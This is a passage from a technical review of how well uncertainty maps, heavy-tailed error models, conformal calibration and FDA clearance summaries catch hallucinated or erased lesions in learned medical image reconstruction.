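Even the better map can miss an erased lesion, because the networks that produce it receive only the finished image. If erasing a lesion makes a patient's image identical to a healthy patient's, both patients get the same map. The design also ties the limits to the brightness of the image. At fourfold acceleration, the upper limit for a brain pixel can't exceed 2.54 times the value shown. If the image shows 0.1 where a lesion has a true brightness of 0.8, the upper limit is at most 0.254. Giannakopoulos and colleagues warn that the map is unreliable when the reconstruction network is confidently wrong. Their examples support using the map for lesions that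 are visible but distorted, but offer little support for using it to find erased ones.

Samples from a generative model can agree on something false, so it is misleading to treat their spread and fabricated structure as the same thing, as some researchers do. For example, *Multi-Source Static CT with Adaptive Fluence Modulation to Minimize Hallucinations* (2025) describes the uncertainty of a generative model as "commonly referred to as hallucinations" and measures it by drawing many samples. Iagaru and colleagues warn that a map based on samples may present a hallucination as a high-confidence feature. Their theorem on feasible sets implies that if realistic images that fit an ambiguous scan agree closely, some details must be false for some patients.

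### A dark map over a missing lesion

Suppose that a pixel has the value 1 if there is a lesion and 0 if there isn't, and that the data fit both equally well. Of the training patients with such a scan, 1% had the lesion. An ideal sampler then shows it in 1% of its images, and the standard deviation is

√(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.10

When this system scans a patient who has the lesion, the software draws eight samples. The chance that all eight omit the lesion is 0.99⁸, or 92%. In that case the samples agree perfectly, so the map is zero at this pixel, and the image shows healthy tissue. With 20 samples the chance is still 82%, and with 100 it is 37%. The software would have to draw about 300 samples for the lesion to have a 95% chance of appearing in at least one.

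More samples don't solve the problem, because even with an unlimited number the map would show only 0.10 at a pixel where the error is 1. The sampler is still working correctly. If the software shows healthy tissue for every patient with this scan, the map correctly gives the typical error across all of them (the root mean square), but it understates the error tenfold for the patient with the lesion.

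In a specialist clinic, the map can also be wrong for the group. If 30% of the clinic's patients with this scan have the lesion, the correct standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.46. A sampler trained on the original patients still gives 0.10, because the scan doesn't show that this patient comes from a different population. If the training data contained no such lesions, the sampler gives zero.

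Invented structure can look just as certain. Suppose 99% of the training patients had a particular small vessel, and a new patient's scan data can't show whether it is there. Nearly every sample will include the vessel, and the map will again show 0.10, even if the patient doesn't have it.

### Neighbouring pixels and edges

A map also omits how pixels vary together. Suppose a possible lesion covers 36 pixels and appears as a whole in 30% of the samples. Each pixel then has a standard deviation of 0.46. If each pixel were bright in a random 30% of the samples, independently of its neighbours, the map would be identical, but the pattern would be harmless grain. The difference appears only when the software averages the 36 pixels in each sample. Across samples, that average has a standard deviation of 0.46 for the lesion and 0.08 for the grain.

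Uncertainty about position causes similar confusion. If every sample shows a lesion, but in one of four places with equal probability, each place has a standard deviation of 0.43. A radiologist might read the map as doubt about whether the lesion exists, when only its location is uncertain.

The ultrasound study suggests another display, a composite image that takes each pixel from a randomly chosen sample. This too breaks up structures. A lesion that appears in 30% of the samples would become scattered bright dots that look like noise.

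Edges cause the opposite problem, because they are bright in almost every map. Suppose a pixel lies on the border between tissue with a brightness of 0.2 and tissue with a brightness of 0.8. If the border's position is uncertain by a quarter of a pixel, the pixel's value is uncertain by 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. That is more than the 0.10 for the rare lesion, although nobody would treat a patient differently because of such a small shift. In the maps by Eldaly and colleagues, uncertainty was higher where brightness changed and lower in uniform areas. An image of the brain has borders everywhere, so a radiologist would soon learn to ignore bright lines. An erased lesion leaves a uniform area, which has no edges to appear bright in the map.

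This also makes the examples of bright maps over lesions harder to interpret. A visible lesion has an edge, so part of the brightness may come from the edge, whether or not the lesion is real. A fair test would compare false lesions with real ones of the same size and contrast.

### Arbitrary and consistent errors

Language models have a similar problem, as Xia and colleagues note in the DREAM report, using a distinction from Farquhar and colleagues (2024). Some false answers are arbitrary, meaning they change when someone asks the same question again, for instance because the random seed is different. Others are consistent across repeated questions, possibly because the training data were flawed.

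Farquhar and colleagues detect arbitrary errors with a measure called semantic entropy. The software puts the same question to the model several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. It then calculates

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.3. A high value is a good reason to distrust the answer. But if the model repeats the same false answer ten times, the entropy is 0, just as it would be for a correct one.

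An uncertainty map built from repeated samples shows where the samples disagree. If one of eight samples contains an invented lesion that changes the pixel value by 1, the standard deviation there is 0.33 and the map is bright. If all eight contain the same lesion, the map is dark there. The map can also miss a lesion that appears in very few samples, and replacing the standard deviation with entropy doesn't fix this. When 1% of samples contain the lesion, grouping them by whether it is present gives an entropy of 0.06 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69.

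Xia and colleagues suggest averaging several runs to reduce hallucinations. In one of their examples, averaging three diffusion models, each working on slices in a different direction, gave a better result than a single run. Averaging suppresses errors that vary between runs but leaves consistent ones in place. It can also weaken real structure, since a real lesion that appears in only one of eight samples keeps an eighth of its contrast in the average.

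### What to show instead of a map

Semantic entropy has one advantage over a pixel map because it groups answers by meaning. The equivalent in imaging is to report the uncertainty of a finding. *How Should We Evaluate Uncertainty in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction?* (2025) takes a step toward this by reconstructing a brain scan with an ensemble, outlining the anatomical structures in each reconstruction, and measuring how much their volumes and boundaries vary. A doctor tracking brain shrinkage can use a range of volumes directly, which is hardly possible with thousands of pixel values.

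For a suspected lesion, a reader or detection software could examine each of 100 samples. If 30 show the lesion, its estimated probability is 30%, give or take about 9 percentage points for the limited number of samples. Counting whole lesions avoids the problems with neighbouring pixels and edges. It also makes it possible to correct for a different patient population:

new odds = old odds × (odds in the clinic / odds in the training data)

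In the rare-lesion example, the sampler gives odds of 1 to 99, the same as in the training data. In the clinic where 30% of patients have the lesion, the corrected odds are 30 to 70, which is right. However, the correction assumes that the lesion looks the same in the clinic as in the training data and that the clinic knows how common it is. It also fails if no sample shows the lesion, because multiplying odds of zero can't raise them.

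Software could also show the main alternatives side by side, such as one image with the lesion and one without, along with the share of samples in each group. A radiologist could then see what the scan doesn't determine and order another sequence to resolve it. For rare disease, random sampling is an inefficient way to find the alternative image. The pasting procedure by Iagaru and colleagues is better suited to this because it starts from a specific doubt and doesn't depend on how common the lesion was in the training data.

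A program can also predict the error from more than the model's own spread. Zhao and colleagues trained one on 55 features of each point, including the difference from three conventional reconstructions and the mismatch with the measurements. Conventional methods may not share the network's errors, so the comparison can reveal some that an ensemble repeats. But if the measurements contain no trace of a lesion, the conventional methods are likely to omit it too. On CT scans of eight people, a version that also used a neural network and additional human training scans reached a correlation with the error of 0.57 inside the body, compared with 0.07 for the spread alone. On eight more people, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.05. All the X-ray data were simulated, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the program helps anyone detect lesions.

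Only new measurements can settle such a case. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) proposes using uncertainty during the examination to decide how long to scan, and Giannakopoulos and colleagues describe it as controlling the uncertainty of clinical measurements, not of single pixels. Scanning longer when uncertainty is high is sensible. Stopping early when it is low is risky, because the patient with the rare lesion has a dark map and would get the shortest scan. It would be safer to set a minimum scan time from tests with known lesions and use the uncertainty only to extend it.

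## Modelling large errors and calibrating error bars

An uncertainty map may give a standard deviation of 0.02 at a pixel. The probability of an error of 0.2 there depends on how the errors are distributed. Some researchers train networks to model occasional very large errors. Others widen a network's existing error bars until they contain the true value at a stated rate on other patients' scans.

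### What squared-error training assumes

A residual is the difference between the output and the reference image at one pixel. If residuals r follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their probability density is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), and its negative logarithm is r²/2σ² plus a constant. Minimising squared error therefore maximises the probability of the training images, provided the residuals are normal with the same σ everywhere. In the same way, minimising absolute error corresponds to a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−√2|r|/σ).

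A network trained on squared error learns the average image even if its residuals aren't normal. Assuming normal residuals does harm when someone uses the typical error to judge how likely a large error is. In images of 512 by 512 pixels (262,144 in total), a normal distribution would put about one pixel in every seven images beyond five standard deviations. Under a Laplace distribution with the same variance, the chance per pixel is exp(−5√2) = 0.00085, which gives about 223 pixels in every image.

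The lesion in the PSNR example differed from its surroundings by 0.2, and the typical error was 0.02, so erasing the lesion would leave residuals of ten standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, one pixel in about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ images would have a residual that large, so a missed lesion would be practically impossible. Large errors are much more common under heavy-tailed distributions.

### A distribution with an adjustable tail

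The generalised Gaussian distribution includes both the normal and the Laplace distribution. Its density is

p(r) = β / (2αΓ(1/β)) × exp(−(|r|/α)^β)

where α is the scale, β is the shape and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A lower β means a heavier tail. The table gives the expected number of pixels with large residuals in a 512 by 512 image when the variance is the same for each shape.

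| Shape β | Pixels beyond 5 standard deviations | Pixels beyond 10 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 0.15 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1 (Laplace) | 223 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1,345 | 86 |

To train a network with this distribution, researchers minimise the negative logarithm of the density. For an output x̂ and a true value x, the loss at each pixel is, apart from a constant,

(|x̂ − x|/α)^β − log(β/α) + log Γ(1/β)

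As in the loss for a predicted standard deviation, the second term keeps the network from calling every pixel uncertain. The variance follows directly from the two parameters:

σ² = α²Γ(3/β)/Γ(1/β)

At the same α, the standard deviation is 0.71α for a shape of 2, 1.41α for a shape of 1 and 10.95α for a shape of 0.5.

### Predicting scale and shape at each pixel

In *Uncertainty-Guided Progressive GANs for Medical Image Translation*, Upadhyay, Chen and colleagues (2021) have the network predict both parameters separately for every pixel. Their system, UP-GAN, is a chain of three GANs. Each generator outputs an image, a map of α and a map of β, and the variance formula turns the two maps into an uncertainty map. The next generator receives the original scan along with the previous image multiplied, pixel by pixel, by this uncertainty map. This makes the uncertain regions stand out, so the generator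 learns to focus on them.

In the hardest test, UP-GAN generated head CT images from PET scans, with 29 patients for training and 15 for testing. Its SSIM was 0.95 and its mean absolute error was 24.7, compared with 0.90 and 35.4 for MedGAN, the strongest competitor. Without guidance from the uncertainty maps, the SSIM fell to 0.87 and the error rose to 40.7, worse than all three competitors, so the guidance seems to account for the whole advantage. Uncertainty was highest around the nasal cavity and inner ear, where the bone is thin and intricate. On MRI scans accelerated 12.5-fold, UP-GAN had a higher SSIM than MedGAN but a slightly lower PSNR.

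The later networks in the chain receive no new measurements, so where the PET scan doesn't determine the bone, they can only produce a better guess. A sharper guess in a doubtful region may be harder for a radiologist to question.

### Adding error bars to a frozen model

A hospital can't retrain a vendor's network to make it output α and β. *BayesCap* (Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues, 2022) avoids retraining by leaving the original network frozen and training a second one on its output images. The second network learns to reproduce each image and to predict α and β for every pixel. Training first puts most weight on copying the image, then gradually shifts towards fitting the errors.

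In generating T2-weighted from T1-weighted MRI, BayesCap's uncertainty correlated with the actual error at 0.58, compared with 0.52 for a network trained from scratch with a normal error model and 0.47 for the best method based on dropout or altered inputs. BayesCap also took a third to a fifth of the training time. These correlations may partly reflect the easy background, as in the CT example in the previous section. Like the networks that Giannakopoulos and colleagues used for their maps, BayesCap receives only the finished image, so it can miss an erased lesion.

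### Results with corrupted inputs

Researchers expected heavy-tailed models to cope better with unfamiliar noise, because a few outlier pixels would affect their training less. In *Robustness via Uncertainty-aware Cycle Consistency*, Upadhyay, Chen and Akata (2021) added the generalised Gaussian loss to CycleGAN, trained the model on clean images and tested it on corrupted ones. They measured SSIM for T1-to-T2 translation at increasing noise levels.

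| Corruption | New method | Best of the four competitors shown |
|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed noise | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Uniform noise | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Randomly replaced pixels | 0.85 | 0.73 |

These scores compare the output from a corrupted scan with the same network's output from the clean scan. A network that produced the same brain for every patient would score a perfect 1, so the table shows stability but is weak evidence of accuracy. On street scenes, where the researchers also compared the results with the ground truth, the new method still lost much less quality than CycleGAN.

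The learned parameters also did better than fixed normal and Laplace versions at all noise levels. But the fixed versions used the same shape and scale for every pixel, so some or all of the gain could come from letting the scale vary, which a normal model can also do.

Upadhyay, Sudarshan and Awate (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware GAN with Adaptive Loss for Robust MRI Image Enhancement*, reconstructed MRI scans from 30% of k-space and examined how the shape and scale parameters changed when the measurements were noisier than in training. At the highest noise level, PSNR had fallen from 31.2 to 28.0 dB, so the typical error had grown by about 45%. The average shape fell only from 0.61 to 0.57, and the average scale from 0.007 to 0.006. Under the variance formula, these averages imply that the predicted error rose by about 10%, and by less than 40% even allowing for rounding. The calculation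 is rough because it uses averages over many pixels, but it suggests that the error bars grew less than the errors did.

BayesCap had a similar problem. In its developers' test on photographs, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to the inputs roughly quadrupled the mismatch between predicted and actual squared error, from 0.014 to 0.059. These two tests give little reason to trust the error bars from heavy-tailed training on noisy scans, though such training may well produce better images from them.

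In the experiment most relevant to fabricated structure, Upadhyay, Sudarshan and Awate trained a T1-to-T2 network only on healthy people and then inserted artificial lesions into test scans. In the two slices they show, the predicted shape parameter was much lower inside the lesion than elsewhere, and the uncertainty map was bright where the error was large, as a radiologist would want. However, the lesion was plainly visible in the T1-weighted input, and two slices are too few to estimate a detection rate.

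Newer methods often predict an upper and a lower limit for each pixel, as Giannakopoulos and colleagues did for MRI in 2026. This needs no formula for the tail and lets the error bar be longer on one side than the other.

### Why heavier tails can still lose a lesion

With this loss, the penalty for an error scales as the error to the power β, so the gradient that corrects it scales as the error to the power β − 1. If the shape parameter β is 2, an error ten times as large produces a gradient ten times as large. If β is 1, the gradient stays the same size, and if β is 0.5, it is only about a third as large. A small β therefore protects training from corrupted pixels, but it also weakens the correction for rare lesions, because these also appear as large errors.

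In the two-pixel scanner, training on absolute error (a fixed shape of 1) removed the rare lesion completely. Any fixed shape below 1 does the same, and the best output stays (5, 5) until more than half of the patients with that reading have the lesion. The network can still predict a large α there, so the uncertainty map may show a trace of the lesion even though the image does not.

The loss also treats each pixel's error as independent of its neighbours' errors. In the erased lesion, 36 pixels are each off by ten standard deviations. With a shape of 0.5, the probability of such an error is 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ for one pixel, but about 10⁻¹²⁵ for all 36 together. The heavy tail therefore makes isolated large errors plausible, but a whole missing lesion remains virtually impossible under the model. The network also learns α and β from errors in the training images, which don't show how it fails on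 a disease that those images don't contain.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration doesn't depend on a correct formula for the errors. It checks the error bars on held-out scans and adjusts their width until they meet a stated coverage rate. Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, applied it to accelerated knee MRI and to microscopy:

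1. Train a network to output an image and, for each pixel, a rough lower and upper error bar.
2. Run the network on n calibration images that have references and played no part in training. Multiply all the bars by a number λ large enough that almost every true pixel value falls inside.
3. Calculate the share of pixels outside the bars in each image, average it over the n images and add a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n).
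4. Lower λ in small steps for as long as this total stays within the allowed share, such as 10%.
5. Use the last acceptable λ for every new scan. If the rough bar at a pixel is ±0.02 and λ is 1.5, the calibrated bar is ±0.03.

Calibration guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that on average no more than 10% of the pixels in new images will fall outside their bars. Here δ, also 10% in these experiments, allows for the chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative. The guarantee holds for any network and any distribution of errors. If the rough bars are poor, calibration makes them wider, perhaps too wide to be useful. Of four ways of producing the rough bars, predicting upper and lower limits gave the narrowest calibrated bars. The normal error model was the hardest to train, and its training failed on the images of white blood cells.

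With the researchers' 3,474 knee slices for calibration, the safety margin is 1.8%, so the bars could miss at most 8.2% of the pixels in those slices to meet the 10% limit. With 100 images, the margin would be 10.7%, so no value of λ would meet the limit. In their experiments, the researchers used tighter formulas that need fewer images.

The guarantee requires new scans to come from the same distribution as the calibration scans. The researchers randomly split individual slices between training, calibration and testing, so slices of one knee could end up in all three groups. The result applies to another slice from that collection, but a hospital needs a guarantee for its next patient. At 35 slices per knee, 3,474 slices are equivalent to about 100 patients. If all slices of a knee had similar errors, the margin would be closer to 10.7% than to 1.8%.

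### What a 10% allowance permits

An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so a 10% allowance lets the error bars miss the true value at 6,553 of them. With pixels of 1 mm, a round lesion 8 mm across covers about 50 pixels. The error bars could miss every pixel in about 130 such lesions and still meet the guarantee.

Averaging over patients hides the lesion further. If one patient in 100 has such a lesion and the error bars miss it every time, the average share of missed pixels rises by less than 0.001 percentage points. A stricter allowance is hardly practical either. The allowance would have to be below 0.08% for a single lesion to exceed it, and calibration with the simple safety margin above would then take about two million images.

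Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that error bars can meet the target overall while consistently failing at the most difficult pixels. To detect this, they sort the pixels into four groups by the width of their bars and compare the groups' miss rates. This is a useful check on the bars as a whole, but it can overlook an erased lesion with narrow bars, because the lesion's pixels are grouped with thousands of correct ones.

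Calibration also multiplies every error bar by the same λ, so it can't reveal a region that the original map left dark. The map's pattern and its correlation with the error stay the same. In one of the published knee images, the calibrated map is bright over an invented structure, but the network's bars must already have been wide there before calibration.

### Bounding a diagnostic output

Researchers can calibrate error bars for the answer to a clinical question instead of for pixels. *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2024) does this with a network that estimates the probability of a meniscus tear in the knee. The method gives a range for the probability the network would have output from the full scan.

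In the simplest version, each calibration patient has a full scan and a simulated fast one. The researchers run the tear detector on both and record the absolute difference between its two outputs. With 99 calibration patients and a 95% target, they take the 95th smallest difference. If it is 0.12 and the detector gives 0.30 on a new patient's fast scan, the range for its output on the full scan is 0.18 to 0.42. This works because the new patient's difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest.

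This version gives every patient a range of the same width. Two others draw 32 possible images from a generative model, run the detector on each, and widen the range if its answers vary. Wen and colleagues used the width to decide when to stop scanning. They started at 16-fold acceleration and added measurements until the 99% range was narrower than 0.1. In a simulation on eight knees, the fixed-width version always needed twofold acceleration, whereas the two adaptive versions averaged 5.2-fold and 6.8-fold, with coverage close to 99%.

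A range for the tear is much more useful than thousands of error bars for individual pixels, but it describes the detector's output on a full scan. If the detector would miss a tear even on the full scan, the method can give a narrow range near zero and still be correct by its own definition. Wen and colleagues state that they don't assume the detector is accurate.

The 95% is again an average over patients. If 5% of patients have a tear, coverage could be 95% even if the ranges were wrong for all of them and right for everyone else. A developer can prevent this by calibrating on patients with tears, which requires at least 19 of them for a 95% range and at least 99 for a 99% range. Because nobody knows in advance which new patients have a tear, the software would have to use that range for every patient, or the wider of two ranges calibrated on patients with and without tears. Healthy patients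 would often need a longer scan, but the guarantee would then hold for patients with tears, who could be harmed by a missed diagnosis.

### Bounding an image-quality score

A related method gives a lower bound on the PSNR or SSIM of a fast scan without using the reference image. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems*, draw 32 plausible images for the scan and score the reconstruction against each, treating each as the true image. For a 95% bound, they take a score near the bottom and correct it using calibration images. They also bound DISTS, a measure based on a trained vision network. An earlier study found that, of 35 measures, DISTS agreed best with radiologists' ratings of noise, contrast and artefacts.

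On knee scans, the bounds held for 95% of slices at each acceleration factor, as intended. When Wen and colleagues used the DISTS bound to decide when to stop scanning, the average acceleration was 4.0, compared with 2.0 for a bound that didn't adapt to the scan. The bound held for 93.2% of the slices accepted this way. This figure can fall below 95% because the guarantee applies to each acceleration factor separately, not to the slices accepted.

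The bound has the same weaknesses as the score. In a second experiment, the software accepted any slice whose PSNR was shown to be at least 33 dB. The slice with the invented lesion in the earlier example has a PSNR of 33.83 dB, so the software would accept it even with a perfect bound. DISTS is more sensitive to structure, but its agreement with ratings of noise and artefacts doesn't show that it detects a missing lesion. The method is better suited to finding scans that are poor overall.

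*Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) extends this approach to several quantities at once. This matters because five separate 95% bounds could all be correct for as few as 75% of patients.

### Calibration for a different clinic

All these guarantees can fail if the clinic's patients differ from the calibration patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that coverage falls below the stated rate even when only the mix of diagnoses changes. A clinic that knows its mix from past records can reweight the calibration patients to match. If the images themselves change, the paper recommends collecting a new calibration set. However, such a set is often unavailable when a model goes into use, as *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*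 points out.

Mild shifts in the data may reduce coverage only slightly. Wen and colleagues calibrated their 90% quality bounds on the central slices of knee scans and tested them on slices up to ten positions away. The bounds for SSIM and DISTS still held more than 90% of the time. Coverage for PSNR fell below 90% only beyond the seventh position, and coverage for LPIPS, another network-based measure, declined slightly. But all the scans came from the same collection, so the test is weak evidence of how the bounds would perform with a new scanner or disease.

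For larger shifts, weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration patients who resemble those at the clinic. Suppose that 90 of 100 calibration patients had scanner A, with errors of at most 0.1, and ten had scanner B, with errors between 0.2 and 0.4. The standard 90% error bar equals the smallest scanner B error. In a clinic where half the patients have scanner B, that bar covers only about 55% of all patients. Matching the clinic's mix requires giving each scanner B patient nine times the weight of each scanner A patient. The bar then rises to the ninth-smallest of the ten scanner B errors, which restores 90% coverage. But it now depends almost entirely on ten patients, and if the calibration set had no scanner B patients, the method would have no scanner B errors to reweight.

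In practice, the weights have to be estimated. In *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026), which calibrates volumes measured on 3D scans, a classifier learns to distinguish the clinic's scans from the calibration scans. If it gives a calibration scan the probability p of coming from the clinic, the weight is

w = (number of calibration scans / number of clinic scans) × p/(1 − p)

*COMPASS* (2025), a similar method for measurements based on outlined organs or lesions, proves that coverage holds under such a shift if the weights are exactly right, but the proof doesn't extend to estimated weights. The weights also depend only on how a scan looks, so the error bars don't change if more lesions are erased without a trace.

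*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of brain-network analysis, recommends combining weighting with separate calibration for each patient group, because coverage can be good on average but poor for a minority. These proposals come from neighbouring fields. Wen and colleagues, who studied reconstructed images, left corrections for shifted data to future work.

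### A guarantee for one scan

In CT, the physics can provide a guarantee for an individual patient without any calibration patients. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (Gätzner and Kirschner, 2026) uses a scanner's ability to record its X-ray views one after another. Before each new view, a network reconstructs the image from the earlier views, and the software uses this image to predict the next photon counts. Each prediction's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual counts, and B is the sum of these scores.

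The software then calculates the same sum, L(x), for any candidate image x, using x to predict all the views. The image remains plausible if

L(x) ≤ B + log(1/δ)

For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05 and the last term is 3.0. The true image is rejected only if the predictions made in advance fit the counts more than 20 times better than the truth does, and random noise causes this in at most 5% of scans. A better network lowers B and leaves fewer plausible images. In the tests, learned methods gave much smaller sets than classical ones. If the network predicts poorly for an unfamiliar patient, the set grows, so the guarantee still holds if the patient population shifts. It requires a correct forward model, including the noise, and patient movement would make that model wrong.

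Gätzner and Kirschner use the set to detect hallucinations by flagging any reconstruction that falls outside it. This is a more exact form of the data-consistency check, with a threshold derived from the noise in each scan. Like that check, it cannot distinguish between images that differ only in the null space, because L is identical for them.

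## Judging what regulatory clearance shows

Hospitals rarely have the reference scans and staff to test a reconstruction product thoroughly before buying it, so they usually rely on a regulator having cleared it for sale. The US FDA publishes summaries of the tests behind these clearances. These summaries contain a good deal about image quality but very little about fabricated structure.

### What the FDA compares

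The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Delfino and colleagues, who work at the agency but don't speak for it, explain that most imaging devices fall into class II. The manufacturer files a notification called a 510(k), and the FDA decides whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the change raises no new kind of safety question. The FDA then "clears" the device. It reserves the word "approval" mainly for class III devices, which need much stronger evidence.

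The tests have to support the device's indications for use, the official statement of what it is for. An MRI scanner is typically indicated for producing cross-sectional images of the body that may assist a trained physician in diagnosis. A manufacturer can support such a general claim with laboratory measurements, overall ratings of image quality and some sample images. Delfino and colleagues point out that this evidence generally doesn't include results for specific clinical tasks, and that users can't assume the device suits all of them. A manufacturer that wants to claim more, for instance that small metastases remain visible, can submit data for that task and have the claim added.

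The predicate may itself contain a learned reconstruction, and then the comparison can't reveal lesions that both networks erase.

### What the public summaries report

In June 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared two Siemens MRI scanners whose software includes Deep Resolve Boost, which produced new artefacts in Hakim and colleagues' study. The predicate device was an earlier Siemens scanner. Much of the clearance summary covers the magnet, coils and other hardware, and the three Deep Resolve networks share one table.

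Siemens trained and validated Boost on more than 25,000 slices from one common type of sequence, 10,000 from another and a million diffusion-weighted slices. It made the degraded inputs from full scans by discarding k-space lines and adding noise. It then calculated PSNR and SSIM and, "most importantly", compared images by eye for qualities such as aliasing, sharpness and noise. The summary gives no scores, no pass mark and no count of lesions. Siemens defined no clinical subgroups and, for privacy reasons, did not record age, sex or ethnicity, so a children's hospital can't tell whether any of the images came from children.

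Siemens did more to check Deep Resolve Swift Brain, a network for very fast brain scans. Staff inspected its images for artefacts that the scores don't capture well, and partner hospitals then tried it out. The only clinical study for the scanners involved 12 people and measured nerve stimulation from the changing magnetic fields. Siemens supplied sample clinical images but ran no clinical tests to support substantial equivalence.

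GE HealthCare's AIR Recon DL reduces noise and ringing (false ripples beside sharp edges) in MRI. The FDA (2025) cleared a version of it in December 2025, also as a class II device. Innolitics, a consultancy that summarises FDA clearances, lists the tests for a 2022 version. GE measured noise, sharpness and the visibility of faint objects in phantoms, which are test objects of known shape and material. Readers also compared 22 pairs of images, and in every pair they rated the image from the shortened scan as equal to or better than the comparison image. Even if the readers had been checking for false lesions, finding none in 22 pairs would be compatible with a false-lesion rate of up to 12.7%.

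Another AIR Recon DL summary from Innolitics includes a test much closer to the clinical question. GE put synthetic inserts into four diffusion-weighted brain scans and found a significantly better contrast-to-noise ratio (the insert's contrast with its surroundings divided by the noise) than with the predicate. The ratio would be close to zero if an insert disappeared, so the test could have revealed an erased lesion. But it can miss a weakened one. If the network cuts an insert's contrast from 4 to 2 and the noise from 2 to 0.5, the ratio rises from 2 to 4.

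Innolitics reports that GE measured noise and resolution in phantoms for its CT reconstruction network and used a model observer to test whether faint objects remained detectable. SubtlePET, a PET denoiser from Subtle Medical, received clearance in 2018. Innolitics found no explicit numerical pass marks in SubtlePET's public summary, so a buyer can't tell what result would have counted as a failure.

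| Test | Product | Could it reveal invented structure? | Could it reveal erased structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR and SSIM | Deep Resolve | Hardly, if the structure is small | Hardly, if the structure is small |
| Comparison by eye | Deep Resolve | Yes, if reviewers have the full scan and look for it | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Noise and sharpness in phantoms | AIR Recon DL, GE's CT network | No | No |
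| Faint objects in phantoms | AIR Recon DL, GE's CT network | No, if only the known objects are checked | Only for simple shapes on a plain background |
| Inserts in brain scans | AIR Recon DL | Not away from the inserts | Yes, for lesions like the inserts |
| Ratings of image quality | AIR Recon DL | Only if it looks wrong | Rarely |

The manufacturers may have done more than these summaries show, since the FDA receives a longer file. But a hospital can judge only the evidence it can see, and none of these summaries reports how many real lesions remained visible after processing.

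### Why phantom results don't carry over to patients

Phantom tests come from a time when reconstruction was mostly linear. A method R is linear if, for any two objects a and b,

R(a + b) = R(a) + R(b)

and doubling an object's contrast doubles it in the image. This makes a few simple measurements very powerful. If a faint lesion is added to a liver, the image changes by exactly what the method would make of the lesion alone, whatever the liver looks like. Engineers can therefore image a wire or a pattern of bars, work out how much contrast survives at each spatial frequency (the modulation transfer function), and predict how the scanner will show any other small object. The noise power spectrum does the same for noise, by giving its strength at each frequency.

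A linear method that keeps 90% of a phantom disc's contrast also keeps 90% of a lesion's, so the disc predicts the result for the lesion. This does not hold for a neural network, because it is nonlinear. For example, a simple nonlinear denoiser might delete any detail with a contrast below 3 and leave everything else unchanged. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the disc has a contrast of 10, the disc comes through perfectly with a sharp edge, and the background becomes almost completely smooth because nearly all the noise is below 3. The denoiser is excellent by the usual measures, but it also deletes every lesion with a contrast of 2.

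A phantom with faint discs would reveal the problem with this denoiser. A trained network's errors are harder to detect because its effect on a detail depends on the surroundings. It may preserve a faint disc in plain plastic but replace an equally faint metastasis beside a blood vessel with the normal tissue typical of that location in its training data. A poor phantom result can also mislead, because a plastic cylinder is unlike anything in the training data and the network may still perform well on brains.

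Kc and colleagues conclude that phantom measurements can't show whether a network will hallucinate on patient images. The measurements can still detect a faulty coil, a wrong brightness scale or distorted geometry, and they are cheap enough to repeat.

### A loss that ratings and noise scores missed

Delfino and colleagues describe a CT study in which Jensen and colleagues compared filtered back projection at the standard dose with a learned reconstruction at a reduced dose. The study measured image quality and lesion detection in the same patients.

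| Measure | Standard dose, filtered back projection | Reduced dose, learned reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Average image rating, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio in liver metastases | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Liver metastases detected, of 161 | 159 (98.8%) | 136 (84.5%) |

The learned images scored better on both measures of quality, but readers found 23 fewer metastases with them. As Delfino and colleagues note, the study can't separate the effect of the network from that of the lower dose, so it is not evidence that the network erased anything. This matters less for judging a clearance, because a lower dose is one of the main reasons to buy such a product. A test limited to ratings and noise would have favoured the combination of network and lower dose, even though readers missed more metastases with it.

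### Guidance on AI devices

In January 2025 the FDA published a 67-page draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, under which it would ask for more than it does now. According to Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, the draft recommends managing risks throughout a product's life, from design to use. Xia and colleagues note that it recommends rigorous measures of diagnostic performance and acknowledges the harm from wrong outputs, but doesn't use the word "hallucination". A bigger problem is that sensitivity and similar measures suit software that reports a finding, and a reconstruction network reports none. Someone has to choose a lesion and a reader before sensitivity can be measured.

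The FDA had still not finalised this draft in October 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had placed it on the second-priority list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has now moved it to the top-priority list for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The same list includes a first draft of guidance on generative AI. Final guidance wouldn't be binding either, though manufacturers usually follow it.

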